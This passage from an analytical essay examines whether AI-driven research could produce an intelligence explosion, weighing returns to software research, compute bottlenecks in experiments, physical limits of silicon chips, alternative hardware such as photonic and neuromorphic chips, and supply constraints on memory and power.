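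In the growth model, the effect depends on whether the share of effort lost stays constant or grows with the number of agents. If half of all research effort is wasted at every scale, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as it would without the waste. But at r = 1.2, each doubling still takes only 89% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. A loss that grows with scale lowers λ, and with it r. Suppose r is 1.2 when λ is one. If doubling the number of agents increased their output by only 78%, λ would be about 0.83 and r would fall to one. A smaller increase would make progress slow down.

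Lambert is describing this growing kind of loss, and existing estimates don't rule it out. They are based mainly on data about human researchers, who probably differ from one another more than copies of a model do. Staff numbers have also grown only two- or threefold a year, whereas full automation could increase the research workforce a thousandfold. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard model sets no firm limit on how much work can be done in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts almost infinite progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

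Lambert also thinks the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents can lower a model's error on a test, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful. During his doctorate, many people were excited about automated searches for better model designs, but these never changed his job. He thinks the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together and balance many measures at once. The agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested improved several benchmarks at once, which partly answers his objection, although people had prepared the benchmarks.

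Lambert's remaining concern is that people will keep deciding which projects get computing power and money. He thinks this would slow progress only slightly. A company could reduce the delay by giving its AI systems more authority, though their mistakes would then waste more of both.

Lambert doesn't estimate λ or r, so his case depends on his experience of how researchers train models. His forecast of more linear progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Lambert expects socially destabilising changes within a few years, and perhaps AI that could replace most remote workers, without an intelligence explosion.

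Wasted effort could prevent a software explosion if it pushed r below one. Retraining is more likely to delay the explosion than to prevent it. But if r stays above one for long enough, an intelligence explosion can start without a breakthrough in substrate.

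## Does the need to run experiments tie progress to computing power?

A high r speeds up progress only if more AI researchers produce more research, and those researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Someone who invents a new way of training models usually has to train one to find out whether it works. Because the test is often itself a computation, a system that can validate its own work could still have to wait for the hardware to do so. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released.

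*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) made an early argument of this kind. It treats an intelligent system as a predictor that updates its beliefs on evidence. By rewriting itself, the system could make its calculations perfectly accurate and as fast as its hardware allows. To improve further, it would need better hardware or data, which it can't get by thought alone. This shows that a limit exists but not how close it is. Forethought's estimate of 12 to 13 orders of magnitude puts the limit a long way off, but a shortage of experiments could slow progress much sooner.

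### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, and the usual choice here is one with a constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be experiment compute, L the amount of cognitive labour (human and artificial) and γ the weight on compute. Research output is then

Y = [γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The elasticity σ can be inferred from how a company responds to prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one. Taxis and drivers, for example, are complements, because a firm with one taxi gains little from a hundredth driver.

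Give the inputs equal weight and start with K = L = 1, so that output is also 1. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes

Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L).

A hundredfold rise in labour gives 2/1.01, or about 1.98, and no amount of labour can more than double output. At σ = 2 it becomes

Y = (½√K + ½√L)²,

and the same rise gives 5.5², or about 30.

| σ | Output with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times | With unlimited labour |
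|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | About 25,000 | No limit |

Any value of σ below one limits output, but the limit rises very steeply as σ approaches one. At σ = 0.91, research could in principle go a thousand times faster on the same chips. The limit also depends on the weights of compute and labour. If compute has two-thirds of the weight and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour raises output by only 50%.

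Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how the conditions for a software-only explosion depend on σ. If σ is above one, the usual condition applies, and r must exceed one. If σ is below one, extra AI researchers eventually add almost nothing, and growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. But if improvements did get easier in this way, a constant number of human researchers could have produced an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

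If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly one, an intelligence explosion requires r multiplied by labour's weight to exceed one. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, r would have to be above three. Ho and Whitfill make this assumption in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* when they warn that compute could pull all their estimates below the threshold. Only the very top of their range for language models, 3.21, is above three.

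### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure σ. They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, average pay, the rental price of computing power and the amount of it used for research. They looked at how computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing power.

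In the first version, K is computing power. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Its standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 by a second method that simulates errors in the data.

The second version assumes that larger models need larger experiments. It replaces K with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its biggest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments of that size would achieve nothing.

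The same purchases can make compute and researchers look like either substitutes or complements. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages and a company responds by using six times as much compute per researcher. Its spending on compute per researcher triples. Since compute got cheaper and took a larger share of the budget, the company seems to be replacing researchers with compute. But suppose its largest training runs also grew tenfold. A frontier-sized experiment now costs five times as much, and the company runs 40% fewer of them per researcher while spending three times as much on them. It spends a larger share of its budget on these experiments even though they got more expensive, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements.

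Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either version. The first rests on better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, and it changed it enormously. The standard errors are little help because they describe the uncertainty within each version, which is far smaller than the gap between the two.

The data are also thin. No company publishes its research compute by year, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 was a third of its spending on training, and applied that ratio to every company and every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates don't change. If it varied, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because assuming a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data. The ratio also seems hard to reconcile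 with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development compute that year went to experiments, though the two figures may be based on different definitions of research and training. The staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees, and much of the pay data is inferred from job adverts and salary websites.

When Whitfill and Wu varied the method, the second estimate of σ stayed near or below zero. The first fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but 0.89 is below one, which implies a ceiling on the speed of progress. That ceiling would make little difference for a long time, since with equal weights it is about 325 times the starting speed.

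The study shows that the answer depends on whether research needs frontier-sized experiments, but it can't establish whether research does need them. It covers only four companies, and none of them experienced the conditions of a software-only explosion. Their compute per employee rose over the decade, whereas in such an explosion the number of researchers would multiply while the chips stayed the same. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

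### Better experiments and cheaper ones

Before this study, the argument relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which with equal weights would cap AI progress at five or six times its present speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the cap between roughly 2 and 100 times the present speed.

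Davidson gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Studies over longer periods find higher values, perhaps because firms eventually redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do that in days or weeks. This may be too confident, since a laboratory that reorganises its research also has to find out whether the new arrangement works.

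The estimates also include only the number of workers, not their skill. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. The median guess was six times. Better researchers pick more promising ideas, design more informative experiments and stop hopeless ones early.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI can predict which research ideas will succeed. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes did this more accurately than human experts, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did it badly. Even a perfect judge of ideas could avoid only the experiments that would have failed. If one idea in ten works, that is nine experiments in ten, and the share can't grow unless good ideas become rarer.

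Efficiency gains could matter more, because they can continue. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles output whatever σ is. If efficiency rose equally for both, σ would stop mattering and the condition for an explosion would again be that r exceeds one. It might not, since running an AI researcher and training a test model are different computations, and the one that improved more slowly would then limit the benefit of improving the other.

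This escape fails in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better algorithms make the final training run more productive by the same factor as the experiments. A company that uses the gain to build a more capable model also needs more capable models to experiment on, so it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before. Davidson replies that if these experiments were essential, progress should already have slowed, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures of four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute and about 3.3-fold growth in the total stock of AI chips. At those rates, the number of frontier-sized runs the stock could support falls by roughly a quarter a year.

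This is a good argument against the extreme view that σ is zero. It is weaker against the view that progress depends on scale, because the largest models were growing throughout the period, and a software-only explosion would take place without that growth.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

Developers already learn a lot from small runs. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to how error falls as size and data increase, and use the curve to predict the error of a much larger model. Chan and colleagues note that such extrapolations can start from very small scales, and think more research could plausibly improve them.

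If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest models is just as informative, a company can do a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their second version, but they point out that a fixed factor changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. It raises output without removing the limit on it. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full run.

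Some improvements barely show up in small training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big runs but relatively small ones in small runs, so a laboratory that tested it only on tiny models might have put it aside.

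Chan and colleagues add that this could bias existing estimates of r upwards. Computing power grew rapidly while researchers were making the improvements behind those estimates, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have depended on that growth. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

A small experiment acts as an evaluator that uses less compute but makes more mistakes. In the earlier worked example, accepting 15% of bad proposals instead of 5% cut the gain per proposal by more than three-quarters. If each test also used a thousandth of the compute, the same chips would still produce more than 200 times the total gain, provided AI could supply enough proposals. But if half the good ideas the small experiment would have accepted show their value only at full scale, it would miss them and do more harm than good, however little compute it used.

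A company can reduce this risk by repeating the most promising experiments at larger sizes, though this restores some of the demand for large experiments. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's results on larger models are encouraging, but a factor of 4.7 is small compared with a thousand.

### Progress that needs few experiments

Davidson's broadest reply is that AI needs only one route to rapid improvement that doesn't depend on experiments requiring a lot of computing power. That route might be better software around a model, better training data or faster code. An engineer who speeds up a calculation without changing its result can check the work by comparing the outputs, without training a large model. AlphaEvolve's own improvements cut the time needed to train Google's language models by about 1%.

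Cunningham and colleagues agree that AI will probably help most where checking takes few resources, but they expect this to produce "growth spurts" that may not last. Code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. And if two necessary processes each use half of a system's computing power, making one of them infinitely efficient only doubles the efficiency of the whole system. Progress would then depend on the other process, which might be the design of new architectures, where checking takes many more resources.

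Davidson thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. In the table, those values give similar results for a hundredfold increase in labour but very different ones for a 100,000-fold increase. If he is right, compute would probably do little to stop an explosion early on but could well stop it later. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude within a year without more hardware. His range for σ rests partly on his judgement that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

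Assessments from 2026 are no more definite. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Based on the limited data available, they say that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group list experiments among several possible bottlenecks and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

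### Measuring σ directly

Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to randomly vary how much labour and experiment compute teams get, then compare the teams' progress. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Based on the production function, the cheapest of these trials would probably reveal little. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1 and by 46% if it is 2. A manager could hardly tell these results apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, output would be 2, 10 or 30 times as high for the same three values of σ, so a useful trial would have to change the amount of labour by a large factor. Companies couldn't do that with human staff, but they could with AI agents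 once the agents can do most of the work.

Even a low σ would support only part of the substrate claim. When labour is plentiful, progress is limited by K, which ordinary chips can supply just as exotic ones can. A shortage of experiments would therefore tie an explosion to how fast factories can deliver computing power. It would require a new kind of chip or material only if the present kind stopped improving or companies could no longer build enough of it.

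## When would new chips or materials be needed, and how soon could they come?

The present kind of chip has almost stopped improving, according to Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that people who expect runaway self-improvement treat computing as an abstraction. They forget that every calculation happens inside an object that takes up space and uses energy. Dettmers knows the hardware well, since he is best known for methods that let developers run and train models with less precise numbers, which need less memory. (He later said that an AI model had written more than 95% of the essay's wording, mostly from remarks he had dictated.)

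### "Computation is physical"

Dettmers starts from the time it takes to move data. A chip can calculate only with numbers that have reached its arithmetic circuits, and numbers stored further away take longer to arrive. Processors therefore keep a small, fast cache of data close to each core and larger caches further away, which are slower even though they use the same technology. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with moving data, and memory now takes up most of a chip's area. Dettmers says engineers could easily fit ten exaflops of arithmetic (10¹⁹ operations a second) on one chip, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

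*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives typical energy figures for CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's chips. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as the operation. Chips save most of this energy by using each number many times after fetching it, which works well in training but less well when a model writes an answer one word at a time.

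Dettmers thinks GPUs reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that designers have since relied on features they can add only once, such as circuits built for matrix multiplication, faster memory stacked beside the processor, and arithmetic with 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expects that in 2026 or 2027 they will run out of better ways to connect whole racks of chips.

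He combines this with a general rule that "linear progress needs exponential resources", meaning that each further step in a field takes several times the resources of the last. AI developers could keep taking such steps at a roughly steady cost while GPUs improved exponentially. Without that improvement, he predicted, scaling would last one or two more years. He doesn't expect software to make up the difference, because he considers the transformer close to the physical optimum. He thinks a superintelligence would fill in gaps but couldn't push the frontier much further or speed up the development, manufacture and testing of memory chips.

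Dettmers thinks there won't be an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't claim that a better kind of chip would make one possible. But his premises make the strongest case that an explosion would require new hardware. If present chips and software are both near their limits, only different hardware could keep progress going.

### Have chips stopped improving?

Prices and performance don't show a peak in 2018. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 from 2016, after inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance for the money, or a gain of about 49% a year over nine years. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023, published in 2026, is also 49% a year. It measures performance in bit-operations, which account for the size of the numbers, so splitting one 8-bit operation into two 4-bit ones wouldn't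 raise it.

This is fairly strong evidence against Dettmers's date, but weaker evidence against his explanation. The figures measure how fast a chip can do arithmetic, not how fast memory can supply it with data. They also can't show whether there will be another one-off feature after the last one. Buyers may not get all of the gain either. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, suggests Nvidia's Rubin chips might cost close to five times as much per watt as the previous generation, because Nvidia tends to charge what the performance is worth.

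Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replies that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), his company's summary of his case, says that leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that serving models to users often uses less than 10%. At those rates, perfect use would speed up training about fivefold and serving more than tenfold. Some of this gain is clearly achievable. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* claims that software alone improved one model's performance per watt by up to five times in a month, though that is a vendor's best case.

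But Dettmers points out that circuits often stand idle because they are waiting for data. In a debate with Fu on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he partly blamed the "von Neumann bottleneck", the delay caused by keeping memory and processor apart. Fu has shown that software can still get a good deal more out of existing chips, but a fivefold or tenfold gain is small compared with what an intelligence explosion would need.

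The rule about exponential resources doesn't exclude a software explosion either. Even if each step takes ten times as much research as the last, progress accelerates as long as r, the returns to software research, is above one. Dettmers doesn't estimate r, so his case against a software explosion depends on his belief that software has little room left to improve.

### How much room is left

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on temperature:

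minimum energy per bit = *kT* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, a warm room, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules,

so one joule can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. To turn this into a limit on chips, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. That allows about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves roughly six and a half orders of magnitude.

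Ordinary silicon can't get that close. A transistor that worked at Landauer's limit would make constant errors, because random heat could flip its bits, and Ho and colleagues think reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Each operation also switches many transistors, somewhere between 30 and 3,000 in an ideal chip, and has to charge the wires that carry the signals:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance of the wires × voltage²).

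The second term is harder to reduce. A wire's capacitance (the charge it takes up per volt) hardly changes per centimetre as wires get thinner, so wires now probably use more of a chip's power than transistors do.

Ho and colleagues gave each quantity a wide range and simulated the combinations. Their central estimate is that silicon can become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. The efficiency of leading AI chips has grown by about 40% a year, according to Robi Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*. At that rate, silicon would reach a 50-fold gain in about 2034, a 200-fold gain in about 2038 and a 1,000-fold gain in about 2043. If AI made chip research ten times as fast, and factories could keep up, the 200-fold gain would take less than two years.

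Smaller transistors can't supply the whole gain. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that transistors will stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres, about the width of three silicon atoms. Engineers would then depend on lower voltages, shorter wires and circuits that waste fewer operations.

Reversible computing could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit, because it avoids erasing information. A newsletter essay, *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, argues that it would be most useful in space, where energy is expensive and heat is hard to get rid of, and much less useful on Earth.

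Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by starting from the brain. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ operations. If training an AI as capable as a top human expert took 10²⁹, the software would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Forethought adds another four to ten orders because the best possible learner could be more efficient than a brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searches blindly, and colleagues can share what they know only by talking. The total possible gain is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

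These are rough guesses, and they assume that an operation in a computer is worth about as much as one in a brain. Dettmers would reject them. He argues that the human brain has reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman couldn't get enough energy from food to supply two larger brains. But that is a limit on digestion, and a data centre can draw millions of times as much power as a brain. His point about the transformer is better, but it concerns how efficiently a network moves data through a chip. A network could do that almost perfectly and still need far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. Genewein and colleagues also cite estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard has fallen three- to sixfold a year, and in the recent part of that period most leading models were transformers.

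A physical limit on chips mainly restricts how far an explosion could go. Ho and colleagues calculate that if silicon reached their median estimate of its physical limit, a year-long training run that used as much energy as the world did in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ operations, about ten billion times as many as GPT-4's training took. Shortages of money, factories and power stations would constrain training long before silicon reached that limit.

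New hardware would be needed to *start* an explosion only if software returns were too low on their own, ordinary chip improvements were too small to make up the difference, and building more ordinary chips also failed to do so. Dettmers gives reasons to believe the first two conditions hold. But in Forethought's "gradual" scenario, the explosion begins with more factories and doesn't depend on a new kind of chip.

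### What could replace today's chips?

Some companies are designing chips that give up flexibility and can produce more text per watt. Etched builds the transformer's structure into its chips, and Taalas goes further by wiring in the weights of one model, according to the newsletter essay *We wouldn't build a GPU today*. Such chips would suit a self-improving system badly, because a new model might replace the old one before the factory had delivered the old one's chips.

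Computing in memory reduces the need to move data. Engineers store a network's weights as the electrical conductance of tiny memory cells in a grid, then apply a voltage to each row. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along each column. The column totals are the product of the weight matrix and the list of input voltages, computed without moving the weights. In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (2025), Zuo, Wang and colleagues solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices to 24-bit precision, unusually accurate for an analogue device. They projected speeds a thousand times those of digital processors, but only for larger circuits than they tested. The matrices in language models have thousands of rows. Conductance also varies between cells and drifts over time, rewriting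 wears many cells out, and converting signals between analogue and digital form can use up much of the energy saved.

A photonic chip multiplies with light. It varies the brightness of a beam to represent one number, then passes the beam through a component that dims it in proportion to another. One beam can carry many signals at different wavelengths, which is why *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* rates optical computing as the most promising alternative. In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues at the company Lightmatter ran standard image and language models on a prototype photonic processor. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts, or about 0.8 trillion operations per joule. That is less efficient than the H100, a three-year-old commercial chip with a maximum of 1.4 trillion.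 Optical components are also far larger than transistors, and the processor still needs electronics to store the numbers and convert the signals.

A neuromorphic chip keeps memory next to the circuits that use it, and its artificial neurons send brief pulses only when there is a signal to pass on, so inactive parts use little energy. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Abreu, Shrestha and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to an Intel research chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as comparable transformers on a small GPU and used half the energy. But they had to choose a model that avoids ordinary matrix multiplication. Most current models use nearly all their numbers at every step, which leaves few inactive parts to save energy. The largest models also have thousands of times as many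 parameters as the one tested.

Ordinary chips spend energy to stop random thermal fluctuations from disturbing their bits. Thermodynamic chips use those fluctuations to draw random samples, which many generative models need. Normal Computing sent its first such design, CN101, to the factory in August 2025. *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič et al., 2025), from the company Extropic, estimates that its approach could match a GPU on a simple image task with about a ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate comes from analysis and simulation of a chip that Extropic had not built at full size. Nobody has shown that a leading language model would run well on such a device, and a large saving on random sampling would save little energy overall if the model uses most of its energy for other work.

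The last candidate replaces silicon with another material. In a very small silicon transistor, the gate that should switch the current off loses control of part of the channel, and current leaks through. Two-dimensional semiconductors such as molybdenum disulphide form sheets about three atoms thick, so the gate can control the whole channel. In *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (2025), Ao, Zhou and colleagues describe a working 32-bit processor they made from molybdenum disulphide. It had 5,900 transistors and ran at kilohertz speeds. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, almost 14 million times as many, and its clock is about a million times faster. To close that gap, manufacturers would need to grow nearly flawless sheets over whole wafers and attach metal contacts that let current in easily.

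None of these devices has yet beaten leading GPUs at running or training a large model. If one were needed, a new circuit design would probably arrive sooner than a new material. Existing silicon factories can make neuromorphic and thermodynamic chips, but they would have to change many of their processes to make two-dimensional semiconductors.

### From a predicted material to a working factory

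Hafnium dioxide shows how long even a small change of material can take. By the early 2000s, the insulating layer in a silicon transistor was only about five atoms thick and leaked too much current. A thicker layer of a different oxide could do the same job with less leakage. In *Thermodynamic stability of binary oxides in contact with silicon* (1996), Hubbard and Schlom used published data to work out which oxides would react with silicon at high temperature. Hafnium dioxide was one of the few left after they ruled out most of the oxides.

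Intel announced in 2003 that it had a working combination of a new insulator and new metal gates, and it began selling processors with a hafnium-based layer in late 2007. Getting from a list of candidates to a convincing transistor took about seven years, and getting to a product took four more. If AI had reduced the first seven years to a few days, the whole process would still have taken four years. This was a change to one layer in an established design, at a company that had its own factories and badly needed the result.

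Molybdenum disulphide has had a slower start. Researchers in Lausanne made a good transistor from a single sheet in 2011, and a team in Vienna built a processor with 115 transistors in 2017. By 2025 the number had reached 5,900, doubling about every 17 months. At that pace, it would take another 33 years to reach the H100's 80 billion. A manufacturer could scale up much faster than a university once the process worked, so this isn't a forecast, but it shows how much work remains after a successful demonstration.

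AI has already made the first stage much faster. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals. As well as being stable, a material for chips must have the right electrical properties, form an even film, survive the heat of later manufacturing steps and not contaminate neighbouring materials. Researchers have to make a sample to test whether it meets these requirements.

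Automated laboratories are meant to do this without people. The best known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Software proposes a recipe, robots mix and heat the powders, an X-ray instrument measures the product, and a machine-learning system identifies what is in it. If the recipe fails, the software tries another. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had tried to make 58 new compounds in 17 days and had succeeded with 41. At that rate, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try all of DeepMind's crystals, and a hundred would take about three.

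But the A-Lab may not have made any new compounds. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined its data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that it hadn't. The predictions assumed that each element would occupy its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real materials similar elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The automated analysis also fitted some of the X-ray patterns badly, in ways that a specialist would have noticed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, accepted that people could have analysed the samples better but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

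The A-Lab had an outside test, X-ray measurements of real samples, but it interpreted them with the same assumption about atomic order that it had used to choose its targets. The test therefore missed an error in the predictions. More robots would only have produced mistaken discoveries faster. In cases like this, weak validation also delays new chips or materials.

But the fault was in the analysis, and better software could correct it. Laboratories are also getting faster. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Delgado-Licona and colleagues measured chemical mixtures continuously as they reacted inside thin tubes, instead of waiting for each reaction to finish. They collected at least ten times as much data as earlier systems did. The method suits particles that form in a liquid, but a film on a wafer still has to go through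 a furnace or deposition chamber and then electrical tests.

### AI in chip design

Chip design is easier to automate because engineers already test designs in simulation. Genewein and colleagues mention improvements to production chip circuits among AI's achievements. In one, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own AI chip. Google's engineers checked that the smaller circuit gave the same results, using a kind of check that is nearly as reliable as a mathematical proof.

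It is harder to tell whether a whole layout is good. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as people who took months. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) and found that older techniques and commercial software generally did better. Google objected that Cheng and Kahng's group hadn't trained the system in advance and had given it much less computing power. Google also says it has used the method in several generations of TPU. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because the most relevant designs belong to Google.

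Designing chips faster also doesn't speed up manufacturing. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps and spends around three months in an advanced plant. If AI cut design time from two years to a week, the first chips would still arrive about three months later, and any fault the simulations missed could add another three months.

### Lead times and shortages

Hardware improvements may be slow to arrive, but research into them has been very productive. Forethought estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Most estimates of the equivalent figure for software, r, are between about 0.8 and 1.9. This comparison overstates hardware's advantage, because AI could at first multiply only the thinking that goes into chip research, not the equipment, and because chips are closer to their physical limits than software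 is. The difference is still the main reason Forethought considers acceleration more likely in the chip technology loop than in software.

Forethought, however, estimates that better chips would take many months and new factories would take years. AI would also take longer to automate hardware research than software research, because much of the knowledge is passed from master to apprentice outside AI companies, and because experiments need physical equipment. The earliest gains would probably come from designs that existing factories can make without refitting.

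Even an ordinary new generation of chips takes time to install at scale. Nvidia has announced a rack system called Rubin Ultra NVL576 for 2027, but in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expects companies to finish only part of the installation in 2028 and most of it in 2029. In Chan and colleagues' fast scenario, AI progress speeds up tenfold within about a year and a half. An explosion that fast would be well under way, or would have stalled, before a chip designed at its start was running in large numbers. New hardware would come too late to trigger the explosion, though it could extend or restart it.

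In the meantime, companies are buying far more chips of the existing kind. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If performance per dollar rises by 49% a year, spending must rise by nearly 70% a year to account for the rest of that growth.

Memory supply is one limit on this growth. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on, and SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it already had buyers for everything it would make in 2026. This memory takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so making more of it reduces the supply of ordinary memory. Prices have risen as a result. Lockwood estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips costs $7.7 billion, based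 on what Microsoft paid for one, and rounds this up to $10 billion to allow for higher memory prices. A new memory factory would help, but it takes years to build and equip.

Electricity is also in short supply. GE Vernova, one of the few makers of large gas turbines, said in late 2025 that its orders stretched into 2029. Nvidia says cooling and other losses can leave only about 60% of a data centre's electricity for useful work, so removing every loss would add only about two-thirds to its computing power. More efficient chips would add much more, which makes energy efficiency valuable well before silicon nears its physical limit. Construction has continued despite both shortages. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre has as much computing power as 1.5 million H100s, and that one of Meta's will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

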